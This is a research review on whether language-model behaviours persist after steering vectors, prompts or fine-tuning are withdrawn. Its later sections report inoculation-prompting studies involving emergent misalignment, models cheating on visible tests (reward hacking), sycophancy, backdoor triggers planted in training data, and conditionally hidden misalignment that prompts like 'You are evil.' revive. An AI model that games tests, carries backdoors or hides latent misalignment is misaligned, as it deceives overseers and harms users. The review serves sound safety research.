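# Whether fine-tuned behaviours persist in language models after steering or control is removed

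## What is withdrawn, what can remain, and how it is measured

Developers can change how a large language model answers by giving it an instruction, altering its internal activations while it runs, or training it further. They can later delete the instruction, stop altering the activations, or switch the training to other material. Some behaviours then remain, while others fade or even reverse. A behaviour persists if, after the intervention ends, the model shows it more than it would have without the intervention.

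A company that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests wants the refusals to continue after that training ends and through any training customers add later, while a researcher who makes a model deceitful for an experiment wants the deceit to end with the experiment. Both are using a control method, meaning any outside means of shaping a model's behaviour that they can later take away. Withdrawal is the point at which the method stops acting, and persistence concerns what the model does after that.

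### Weights, activations and context

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training. Meta's Llama 2 models have between 7 and 70 billion of them. Weights stay the same from one conversation to the next unless someone trains or edits the model. The context is the text in front of the model, which consists of any instructions, the user's question, and everything the model has written so far. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from the context using its weights, and they last only as long as the conversation. To compute them, the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. Because each token's vector draws on the tokens before it, the vector at the last token carries information from all the earlier text, as *Scaling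 laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) notes.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, divides control methods into fine-tuning, which updates the weights; prompting, which works through the input; and methods that intervene during generation.

An instruction is the simplest of these. Developers often put it in a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's question and describes how the model should respond. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made a model adopt a character by telling it who it was before asking the question. The instruction changes the context, which in turn changes the activations, but it doesn't change the weights.

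Activation steering goes to the activations directly. The technique, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) helped to establish, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and the number α sets the steering strength. A larger positive α steers more strongly towards the behaviour, a negative α steers away from it, and zero turns steering off.

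To compute the vector v, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses two copies of each multiple-choice question, the first ending with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and the second with the letter for its opposite. It records the activations at the letter in both copies, subtracts the second from the first, and averages the differences over all the questions. The subtraction cancels whatever the two copies share. If activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without, v would be (2, 0), and steering at α = 0.5 would add (1, 0) to each activation. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Plain addition does not adjust for how much of the behaviour the model already shows, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. The same α can therefore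 leave two models showing quite different levels of the behaviour.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with the replies the model should give, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make each token of those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. When the score reflects human preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict them, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning can reward only behaviours that appear in the model's own replies, whereas supervised examples can include replies the model would never have generated by itself.

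Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction alongside them. For a table of weights W₀, the method trains two thin tables B and A and uses

W = W₀ + BA

LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two smaller trained matrices, B and A. A 12,288 by 12,288 weight matrix has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank two have about 49,000 together. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially matches the original, and subtracting BA later restores W₀. A LoRA adapter can therefore be removed as cleanly as a steering vector. Deleting an instruction that was in the prompt during training is different, because the adapter stays. Any claim about persistence has to specify whether the adapter or the instruction was removed.

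### Four ways of withdrawing control

Experiments on persistence follow four arrangements, which differ in where a leftover could sit.

- The experimenter controls a fixed model and then switches the control off. The weights are the same throughout, so a fresh conversation brings back the original model. Within the same conversation the model goes on reading what it wrote under control, a carry-over that *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) calls in-context momentum. Software that stores the activations of earlier tokens to save time may also keep some of the altered ones.
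- The control is present while fine-tuning changes the weights, and absent when people use the model. Inoculation prompting does this with an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, preventative steering with a steering vector for the trait. Anything that lasts is in the weights, but those weights took shape with the control doing part of the work.
- The control serves only to produce training examples. A model answers questions under an instruction or a steering vector, the experimenter keeps the answers and drops the control, and the same model or another one trains on them. This is a form of distillation. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) takes such a route when it writes a conclusion that a model reached in its context into a low-rank adapter.
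- Developers train a behaviour into a model and then train the model on something else. What ends is the training pressure that favoured the behaviour, and later training may wash it out. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, study a close relative: they build a steering edit into the weights and then fine-tune the model on ordinary data.

A modification to a model and the behaviour it produces can last for different lengths of time. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 techniques and includes persistence as a dimension, ranging from changes that last a single session to permanent ones. This dimension describes only how long the modification lasts. A permanent change to the weights could in principle remain while later training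 restores the old behaviour through a different mechanism, which is why Glass and colleagues measure the edit and the behaviour separately.

### The retention ratio

Measurement begins with a score. Bas and Novak had a second language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 against a rubric written for the trait. Others count how often a model refuses, or how long its answers run. Three readings of the score then give retention, the share of the control's effect that is left:

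retention = (after withdrawal − baseline) / (under control − baseline)

Suppose a model scores 20 for flattery with no control, 80 under control and 50 after the control is withdrawn. The control added 60 points and 30 of them remain, so retention is 30/60, or 0.5. A final score of 20 would give a retention of 0, and a score of 80 would give 1. A score of 90 would give about 1.17, meaning that the behaviour grew after the control ended. A score of 10 would give about −0.17, meaning that the behaviour fell below its starting level. Glass and colleagues use the same ratio but call it preservation. The ratio also works for a control that suppresses a behaviour, because the minus signs in the numerator and denominator cancel.

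The ratio is unreliable when the control had little effect. Suppose the scores are 20, 24 and 22. Retention is again 0.5, but an error of three points in the last score would move it to 1.25 or −0.25. In the earlier example, the same error would move it by only 0.05. An average of retention over many behaviours can therefore depend mostly on the few that the control barely changed. Glass and colleagues warn of this sensitivity in their own measure.

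The limits of a scale can also distort retention. If the flattery scale had no upper limit and the true values were 20, 160 and 90, retention would be 0.5. On a scale that stops at 100, the readings would be 20, 100 and 90, and retention would be 0.875, so the ceiling would hide most of the loss. A floor can hide a reversal, because a model that starts at 0 cannot score below it. Different limits make it hard to compare retention across measures. Glass and colleagues decline to compare retention of refusal, a rate that is often near 0 or 1, with retention of answer length, which has practically no upper bound.

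These faults matter when explaining why behaviours persist. A model with a strong initial tendency towards a behaviour starts near the maximum score, so the control can add little and the ratio is least reliable. The baseline also appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so an error in it can make retention look related to the model's starting tendency when it is not. Readers can check for both problems if the three raw scores are printed beside the ratio.

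### What to compare the model with

The original model's score is the baseline, and the controlled model's score shows how much of the control's effect could be lost. Scoring the controlled model just before withdrawal avoids counting earlier losses as effects of the withdrawal. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) observes that models can drift away from their prompts over long conversations, so an instruction may already have weakened by the time it is removed.

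These two reference points are enough for a fixed model, but a study that involves training also needs a model that went through the same training without the control. For example, the scores of 20, 80 and 50 could come from a model fine-tuned on flattering sales talk with an instruction to flatter in every prompt. The model scores 20 before fine-tuning, 80 after fine-tuning with the instruction, and 50 when the instruction is removed. If the same fine-tuning without the instruction also gives 50, the sales talk produced the remaining flattery and the instruction had no lasting effect. If it gives 20, all 30 remaining points are due to the instruction. If it gives 75, the instruction reduced the flattery the model learned by 25 points, even though a retention of 0.5 makes it look as if half of the effect stayed. Persistence in the strict sense is the score after the control is removed minus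 the score of the model trained without it, so it is negative in the last case.

The third model depends on the arrangement. For distillation, it trains on answers the teacher wrote without control. For later training, it is a model that never had the behaviour and receives the same later training. Glass and colleagues fine-tuned unsteered models for this purpose.

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues that pushing a model's activations once and watching them return to normal shows nothing, because any system drifts back when the push stops. Zare instead proposes sustaining the push, releasing it, and measuring recovery in settings that do not bring back the original prompt or reward cue. The test would also include a second system that behaves identically under evaluation but for a different reason, for example because it was prompted rather than trained. If both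 recover alike, the test has not distinguished a stable disposition from a local response.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that a behaviour persists because the model already tended towards it or takes it up easily. A model that mostly gives short answers needs only a slight change to always give them, and its ordinary tendencies still favour short answers when the control ends. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) compares this to political order, which collapses when the police leave if it depends on them, but can survive their absence if it rests on institutions that make good behaviour easy. How easily a model takes up a behaviour is called steerability, the change in behaviour per unit of control. If the explanation is right, different behaviours controlled by the same method will persist to different degrees, depending on the model's starting tendency and steerability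 for each. Steerability is the weaker part of the explanation, because a behaviour that shifts easily under control might shift back just as easily.

The other explanation is that persistence depends on where and how the control method acted. An instruction does not change a fixed model's weights, however readily the model follows it, so deleting the instruction leaves no trace in them. Fine-tuning on examples of the same behaviour does change the weights. Even among methods that involve training, the details could matter. If a control supplies a trait during fine-tuning, the weights are under less pressure to learn it. *Persona vectors* (2025), a research summary from the AI company Anthropic, explains preventative steering this way. If a control was used only to help write the training examples, that pressure remains, because the weights must reproduce the behaviour unaided. If this explanation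 is right, the same behaviour in the same model will persist after one method is removed and vanish after another. Both explanations can be true, since what a method writes into the weights may depend on what the model was already inclined to do.

"Intrinsic alignment" has no settled definition, and related terms mean different things. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), "internal alignment" refers to what measuring tools find in a model's hidden representations. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a model has internal alignment if it maximises the objective its developers gave it, whether or not that objective serves them well. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) uses "intrinsic" for motivation that does not come from outside rewards. Zare writes of durable dispositions, which must hold up under disturbance and changing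 incentives. This report uses "intrinsic alignment", or "disposition", more narrowly than any of these, to mean how far a model already tends towards the target behaviour before any control. The term does not imply approval, so a model can have a strong disposition towards flattery or deceit. It also does not imply that the behaviour will last. According to the first explanation, a strong disposition makes a behaviour last, but experiments have to test this.

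## Steering a model with fixed weights and then switching it off

When nobody changes a model's weights, whatever remains of a control after withdrawal must sit outside them. What the model writes next depends on three things:

probabilities of the next token = F(W, x, C)

W stands for the weights, x for the text so far, and C for the stored activations of earlier tokens. In an ordinary run, C adds no information beyond W and x, because the same model produces the same activations from the same text. Steering changes those activations, so after it stops, x and C can each carry part of its effect. A new conversation replaces both. The effect can then persist only through an external memory, as when some software saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into the next, which puts text from the steered period back into x.

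An experimenter can remove each of these carriers separately. Feeding the steered text to the unsteered model keeps the words but recomputes the activations. An experimenter can also edit an activation directly and leave the words unchanged. Deleting an instruction from the start of a conversation forces the software to recompute the activations of everything after it, so only the model's earlier replies carry the instruction's influence forward.

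### Releasing the control partway through an answer

*Leverage Is Not Reach* uses ordinary activation steering, but takes each steering vector from a single neuron. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed direction to the model's internal state, and the paper steers the model by manually adding more of that direction. Steering with one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply instead of add, so it completes "3 + 4 =" with 12. Steering with another in Qwen3-4B makes the model answer in Chinese instead of English. Simple programs can score both behaviours, so a second language model is not needed as a judge.

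When steered at suitable strengths, each of the two neurons produced its behaviour on every prompt. Ten randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, steered by matched amounts, never did. Steering the language neuron made the model write in Chinese even when it was told to use English. Without steering, neither behaviour appeared.

After release, the rate for the multiplication switch falls to between 0.08 and 0.33, while the rate for the Chinese switch stays between 0.83 and 1.0. These rates are also the retention ratios, because the baseline is 0 and the rate under control is 1.

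Chinese words at the start of an answer were enough to reproduce the language result, so the neuron need not have switched the model into a second stable state. When the unsteered model was given answers that began in Chinese, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with 0 of 12 when the answers began normally. The model computed every activation in this test without steering, so C held no trace of a push. The paper drew the same conclusion from a further check, which pushed in the opposite direction after release.

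The timing of the change to Chinese is also evidence against a second stable state. When the push was about 0.3 times as large as the activation it acted on, the model began writing Chinese at the first token. As the push shrank to about 0.2 times, the change came later, reaching the 96th token. According to the paper, this growing delay indicates a gradual shift rather than a switch that locks into place.

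Timing may also explain the arithmetic result. At all thirteen strengths, multiplication was absent from the first six tokens, and it first appeared at the eighth token. Opening in Chinese almost completely determines the language of the rest of a response, but the first tokens of an arithmetic answer do little to determine which operation the model uses, and the prompt still contains a plus sign.

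The starting tendency was zero for both behaviours, so their very different retention under the same method is not evidence that persistence depends on the model's disposition. The behaviours differed in how much of each could be seen in the written text. The comparison is also loose because the two neurons belong to different models.

The forced opening shows that text is sufficient, but the altered activations may still have contributed in the steered run. The result also comes from only twelve prompts and one neuron. Testing the activations by themselves requires combining ordinary text with altered activations.

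### Whether stored activations can carry an effect by themselves

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which a series of moves leads through eight possible states, and the model writes down the state after each move. Part of each state is a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at the token where the text gave the current hidden bit, which flipped the bit's value inside the model but left the printed letter unchanged.

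The model computed its next state from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit had changed the state the model computed from rather than inserting the answer directly. In the first version, cutting a single attention link between the edited token and the position of the next state removed 94% of the effect. A stored activation can therefore affect later computation even where the text contradicts it.

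In a further test, the model wrote the whole series of states itself. In the second version of the puzzle, it followed the edited branch in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. By then the text also carried the change, because the model had written down the first altered state and could read it back. However, these models had been trained to keep a running state at a specific token. A general-purpose model may have no such token for an ordinary trait.

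Shih and colleagues found no comparable stored state for standard steering vectors. They used a type called a function vector, which they made by averaging the output of selected attention heads (the parts of the model that gather information from earlier tokens) over 45 prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They then added the vector at one layer, at the last token of a prompt with scrambled demonstrations, and subtracted it at a later layer.

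Each layer adds its output to its input, so the vector carries through to later layers unless something removes it. If the layers between ℓ and m have already used it to compute a separate representation of the task, that representation remains after the subtraction and the model still translates. If they have mostly passed the vector along, subtracting it also removes the effect.

The test covered four word tasks in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Seven vectors in each model initially had a clear effect. In all fourteen cases, subtraction removed the task-specific effect until late in the network. Much of it began to survive only between layers 22 and 24 of 28 in Qwen, and between layers 18 and 25 of 32 in Llama. Even this late survival is hard to interpret, because comparison vectors unrelated to the task began to shift the answer earlier, between layers 9 and 15 in Qwen and between layers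 8 and 10 in Llama.

The size of the vectors may help to explain why nothing took hold early. In a closer study of one task per model, the working vector was 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the change that correct demonstrations make at the same place. Shih and colleagues measured effects against a reference run that replaced the last token's activation at every remaining layer with its value from the correct prompt. The full-sized vectors produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, but only 0.7% and 1.7% when scaled down to the length of the change that demonstrations make. The working vectors do not seem to put the model into the state it would reach when doing the task without steering, and there is no obvious reason why a state so far from the usual ones would persist.

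The whole subtraction test takes place while the model computes a single token, before it has written anything. The test is evidence against the push quickly becoming a self-sustaining state, but it has no bearing on what happens once the vector has passed through every layer and helped to choose a word.

### Steering one token and leaving the rest alone

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, letting the vector pass through every layer. The model then wrote the rest of its answer without intervention. They call this prefix steering and compare it with steering at every token.

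The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three tasks each called for one trait, either safety, positivity or politeness, in replies of up to 512 tokens. The other two required the last line of a solution to a mathematics problem to give the answer, in a box for one task and in plain text for the other, after up to 4,096 tokens of working. The steering vector for each of the first three tasks came from 100 examples with the trait and 100 without it. For the other two, it came from 50 problems, each given with and without the formatting instruction.

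Zhu and Zhu used 50 separate examples to choose the steering layer and strength, taking the setting that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a test of general ability. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave and usually reduced ability less, though full steering was still stronger in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, where they varied the length of the steered span, longer spans gave modestly more control but reduced ability more.

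These comparisons are not retention ratios, which would require measuring the behaviour before and after release in runs steered at the same strength. In the study of span length, each length had its own steering strength, chosen from a set of values a factor of ten apart, so a one-token run could be steered much more strongly than a full run.

Attention explains how a hard push at one token can stand in for weaker pushes at many. To compute a new token, the model takes weighted averages over earlier ones. As long as the weights stay fixed, steering a set S of tokens at strength λ changes such an average exactly as much as steering one token j at strength

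β = λ × (sum of aᵢ over S) / aⱼ

where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i. With equal weights, five tokens at strength 0.1 match one token at strength 0.5. Zhu and Zhu compared single-token steering with 128 positions at strength 0.1, and the strength that the formula predicts gave the closest match of those they tried. The result concerns one attention calculation. It does not extend to a whole answer, in which every altered word changes what follows.

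By the same mechanism, prefix steering leaves behind two things that can carry its effect forward: the words written after steering is applied, and the stored activation of the last prompt token. That activation remains altered for the rest of the answer, and every later token can draw on it. Part of what steering changed therefore stays in use after steering stops, much as an instruction at the top of a conversation does. Zhu and Zhu raise both possibilities and state that their experiments do not distinguish between them.

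For refusals, the text likely carries the behaviour forward. In their example the steered model begins with "Sorry", and a refusal naturally follows that word. The format of a final answer is more likely to be carried by the stored activation, since pages of algebra may contain no hint of how the last line should look, unless the model states the format early on. An experimenter could settle this by giving the first half of a steered solution to the unsteered model, which would compute fresh activations for it, and checking how the answer ends. If the answer keeps the format, the text carried it; otherwise, the stored activation was at least partly responsible.

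### An edited self-description and a memory that stays

Agents are models that software runs over long periods with tools and saved notes. These notes can preserve a behaviour after a conversation ends. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, asked what happens when someone edits an agent's description of itself, lets the agent gather memories, and then restores the original description.

In the first experiment, the original description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited one called for concise, decisive answers. GPT-4.1 mini responded to five risky workplace decisions, and GPT-4.1 scored its answers for decisiveness. The score was 2.0 with the original description and 7.0 with the edited one, with or without memories. After Tallam restored the original description and left the memories in place, the score was 5.4. Retention is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0)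 = 0.68.

That experiment had no agent that gathered memories under the original description. The simulated users in the memory phase rewarded speed and confidence, so an unedited agent might have saved much the same notes and also become more decisive. Some or all of the 3.4 remaining points could come from the users rather than the edit.

Tallam then ran a pilot on 18 April 2026 with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks, three repetitions and four conditions per model, for 240 answers in all. Instead of using the judge, Tallam measured how much each answer differed from the control answer to the same task. One version of the measure compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Another counts the character changes needed to turn one answer into the other. The memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers that Tallam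 had written in advance. The table gives the average embedding distances and answer lengths that Tallam reports.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | GPT-4o mini: distance | GPT-4o mini: characters | Claude Haiku 4.5: distance | Claude Haiku 4.5: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | original | none | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edit only | edited | none | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
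| Edit and memory | edited | 50 items | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Reverted | original | 50 items | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

Dividing each answer's distance from the control after the revert by its distance before the revert gives average ratios of 0.78 and 0.80 for the two models on embeddings, and 0.92 and 0.95 on character changes. These high ratios do not establish that the edited behaviour persisted, because the reverted answers may be as far from the control as the edited ones but differ from it in another way. The answer lengths suggest that this happened. The context contained fifty brief answers that the model could imitate, and GPT-4o mini's answers shrank to about a third of their normal length even under the original description.

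Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a behaviour carried by memory from a general sensitivity to added context. A more basic problem is that the 50 items existed before the experiment and contain nothing that the edit produced. A model that never had the edited description but received the same items would get exactly the same input as the reverted model. Persistence in the strict sense, measured against a model without the control, is therefore zero by design, whatever the distances are.

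The planned follow-up, a larger crossed design, adds a condition that restores the description and also clears the memory. If behaviour returns to baseline in that condition but not when the memory is kept, the memory text carries the behaviour over. But on a service that keeps nothing between requests, the model with cleared memory receives the same input as the control, so the outcome is known in advance. Clearing the memory also can't show whether its content mattered or only its presence.

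Tallam also adds neutral filler text of the same length, which can distinguish between those two. If the filler changes the answers as much as the memory does, the models are reacting to a longer context. If the memory changes them more, its content or style matters. The experiment would also need memories that an agent gathered from the same users under the original description to trace that content back to the edit.

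### What a claim of persistence must pass

The experimenter must first start a new conversation and ask new questions, so that no words or stored activations from the controlled period remain. The language switch and prefix steering would both fail this test, because they leave the original model unchanged and their effects last only as long as the conversation.

A conversation is fresh only if the software inserts nothing into it, so the experimenter must also clear any external memory. The safest check is to save the complete input that reaches the model and compare it with the input from an uncontrolled run. If the weights and input are the same, the answers can differ only because tokens are sampled randomly.

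A forced opening, where the experimenter writes the first sentence of the reply, is necessary whenever answers are long, including after training. If a model flatters the user throughout a reply, it may be producing the flattery anew in each sentence, or it may be continuing the tone of the first. Starting the reply with a neutral sentence shows whether the flattery returns without a flattering opening. Giving a flattering first sentence to a model that never had the control applied shows how much flattery the opening alone can produce.

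If a behaviour passes all of these checks in a model whose weights have not changed, the likely cause is a fault in the experiment, such as steering code that is still running. If the model was trained while the control was active, the same result suggests that the behaviour comes from the changed weights.

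## Fine-tuning under an instruction that is later removed

An instruction used only during fine-tuning can have a lasting effect, often the opposite of what it asks for. In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model on examples of bad behaviour and put an instruction to behave badly in front of each one. Without the instruction, the model can then behave better than if it had been trained on the examples alone. Two research groups tested this idea separately and published papers on it in October 2025 under the same main title.

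### Spanish in capital letters

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose worked answers a language model had rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters. When they then gave GPT-4.1 ordinary chat questions, it replied in Spanish and in capitals.

A second round of training used the same questions and answers but put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before every example. When tested without that prompt, the model almost never replied in Spanish but still often used capitals. After training with "You always capitalize your responses." instead, the model replied in Spanish without capitals. In both cases, the model showed the habit named in the prompt far less often than a model trained on the same answers without the prompt.

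A second version used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The table gives the share of test answers that showed one habit without the other, first under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and then with "Be concise." added.

| System prompt during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters | English in capitals, "Be concise." added | Spanish in ordinary letters, "Be concise." added |
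|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Asks for Spanish | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Asks for capitals | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The model in the first row learned both habits together, so almost none of its answers fall in these columns. Asking for capitals worked nearly perfectly. Asking for Spanish worked less well, with only 35% of answers in capitalised English under the plain test prompt. If most of the others were in ordinary English, the model had lost the capitals as well. Something similar happened in GPT-4.1, where asking for Spanish weakened the learning of capitals, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why. Adding two words to the test prompt more than doubled the 35%, so a single test prompt may give a poor picture of what a model has learned.

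An instruction can change what the model learns even when only part of the dataset carries it. After training on half Spanish and half French answers, GPT-4.1 replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half carried the instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably replied in French afterwards.

### Insecure code, cheating and flattery

The more practical experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model that learns to write code with hidden security holes may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on three datasets that have this effect: insecure code, answers that exploit a scoring rule (reward hacking), and statements of odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

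In all three cases, training under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the rate of misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions. After the instruction was removed, the models still wrote insecure code, exploited scoring rules and stated odd tastes, but they showed much less of the general malice that the instruction had described.

The method also worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a behaviour on. The training data held 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a special string and 6,000 secure ones whose prompts did not. Training under an instruction to be evil only when an unusual token appeared made the trigger largely ineffective, even though the instruction did not name the string. An instruction that mentioned evil but no trigger worked much less well.

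Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested in *Inoculation Prompting* whether a model could learn something useful from flawed examples. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the answer to the one visible test. For example, a program meant to find a number's smallest divisor would always return 2 if the test input was 10. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on the given test, the model cheated less after training and wrote more correct programs than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, the model became better at programming than it was before training, probably because the cheating examples still taught it to write valid Python and follow requests.

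In another setting, Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which every review mentioning ambiance had a high score and every other review had a low one. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model about the pattern during training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. In a chat setting, the researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on persuasive but toxic Reddit replies. Four of five instructions to be mean or harassing, given during training, made its later replies less toxic.

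The remaining setting was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Gemma 2B was fine-tuned on conversations in which a user proposed a correct solution to a problem about greatest common divisors and the model praised and confirmed it. Training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later agreement with wrong solutions. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

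Wichers and colleagues compared inoculation with a simpler remedy, adding a safety instruction at test time without changing the training. Inoculation generally did better. When they used it on clean data, which did not contain the unwanted behaviour, task performance did not fall significantly.

### Why asking for a trait can protect against it

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model, which leaves the weights less to learn. The arithmetic of fine-tuning makes this plausible. Training raises the score of each token in the example answers, and the size of the push on that score is

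push = 1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives the token. Suppose a Spanish opening word has a probability of 0.01 without an instruction and 0.95 after the sentence about speaking Spanish. The push is 0.99 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, about twenty times smaller. Nothing in the prompt accounts for the capital letters, so training keeps pushing towards those at full strength.

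If this account is right, the instruction has to describe the trait. For insecure code, an instruction stating that the model's programs often contain subtle errors worked well. A placebo with almost the same wording but no mention of errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string.

In a further experiment, Qwen2.5-7B first learned to speak German when told "You are Alice." and Spanish when told "You are Bob." It was then trained only on German answers. When those answers came with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", the model later spoke German even when told it was Bob, but when they came with "You are Alice.", it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt did not stop German from spreading to other prompts, so its effect came from what the model had learned about Alice. The effect was weaker in another version, where the model learned to associate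 Alice with capital letters.

The account also implies that an instruction should protect better the more strongly it brings out the trait before training. Wichers and colleagues measured both quantities for each candidate instruction. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating in Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. They also sketch a formula for the relationship:

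T_after = T_start + k × (T_data − T_instructed)

T_start is the level of the trait in the original model, and T_instructed is its level when that model is given the instruction. T_data is the target level in training, which the trained model is assumed to reach whenever the instruction is present. The factor k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

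Suppose the original model scores 5 for flattery, the target score in the training data is 95, and k is 0.8. If a weak instruction raises the original model's score to 15 during training, the fine-tuned model scores 5 + 0.8 × (95 − 15) = 69 after the instruction is removed. With a strong instruction that raises the original model's score to 85, the fine-tuned model scores 5 + 0.8 × (95 − 85) = 13.

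In these experiments, the instructions that elicited a trait most strongly before training left the least of it after they were removed, which complicates the idea that steerable behaviours persist. However, the experiments compared instructions for the same trait, so they do not settle whether a generally steerable trait lasts longer than others.

Some results fit the account poorly. None of the instructions to cheat made the original Qwen-2-7B cheat at all, yet several protected it. This version of the model had not been trained to follow instructions, and it may have learned to do so early enough in fine-tuning for the instruction to explain the later examples. In the sycophancy setting, three instructions produced a great deal of agreement but little protection.

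The oddest exception is subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training and 25% after training on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving copy of itself. Instructions to love owls and instructions to hate them both blocked the increase, but an instruction to love birds did not. An instruction to hate owls hardly makes a love of owls less surprising, and Tan and colleagues suspect that the training mainly made the word "owl" more prominent.

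### Learning the trait only for the training context

A model could also lose a trait when the instruction is removed at test time because it learned to show the trait only when the instruction is present, which is called conditionalization. Every training example contains the same instruction, so training can tie the trait to it instead of making the trait general.

Conditionalization appears in the formula as a small k. If an instruction has nothing to do with flattery, and so leaves the original model's score at 5, a k of 0.2 gives a score after removal of 5 + 0.2 × 90 = 23. This is not far from the 13 that the strong instruction produced, but the two scores are low for different reasons. The original model already scored 85 under the strong instruction, so it had little to learn. Under the irrelevant instruction, it learned to score 90 points higher when that instruction is present.

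Researchers can check for this by training under a fixed sentence unrelated to the trait. Replications of seven set-ups from the two October 2025 papers, using weaker models, included sentences such as a fact about the planet Venus and the persona of a perfume designer. Training with irrelevant sentences and then removing them strongly reduced some of the trained traits in one set-up and moderately reduced them in four others. It reduced neither habit in the Spanish and capitals set-up, and the result in the remaining set-up was inconclusive.

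Ordinary inoculation instructions often suppressed the wanted trait together with the unwanted one, as conditionalization would predict. Replacing the one fixed sentence with many rewordings restored much of the wanted trait, but often restored the unwanted trait too. For insecure code, it eliminated the protection against emergent misalignment. Each condition had a single training run, and rewording may also make an instruction worse at accounting for the trait. It is therefore unknown how much of the protection comes from conditionalization, and the share seems to vary between set-ups.

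Other evidence limits this rival account. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky financial, medical and sporting advice. Protection was still strong when they used 64 rewordings of an instruction to give harmful advice, but a system prompt that merely placed the model in an unexplained "quarantine" mode did not protect it. At least in that model, a change of prompt between training and testing is not enough by itself to provide protection.

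The two accounts may also describe stages of one process. When an instruction already suggests the trait, training can strengthen the existing link between them. Once that link accounts for the examples, there is little pressure to learn the trait for all contexts. An irrelevant sentence can also become linked to the trait, but the model has to learn that link from scratch, and the trait may spread to other contexts in the meantime.

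### Conditional misalignment

If a model has learned a trait conditionally, the right prompt should bring it back. Tan and colleagues found early signs of this. Their model, trained on insecure code under the instruction about being malicious and evil, behaved well by default. The prompt "You are evil." easily made it misaligned. The prompt "You write secure code." also had some effect, even though it asks for good behaviour and shares few words with the training instruction.

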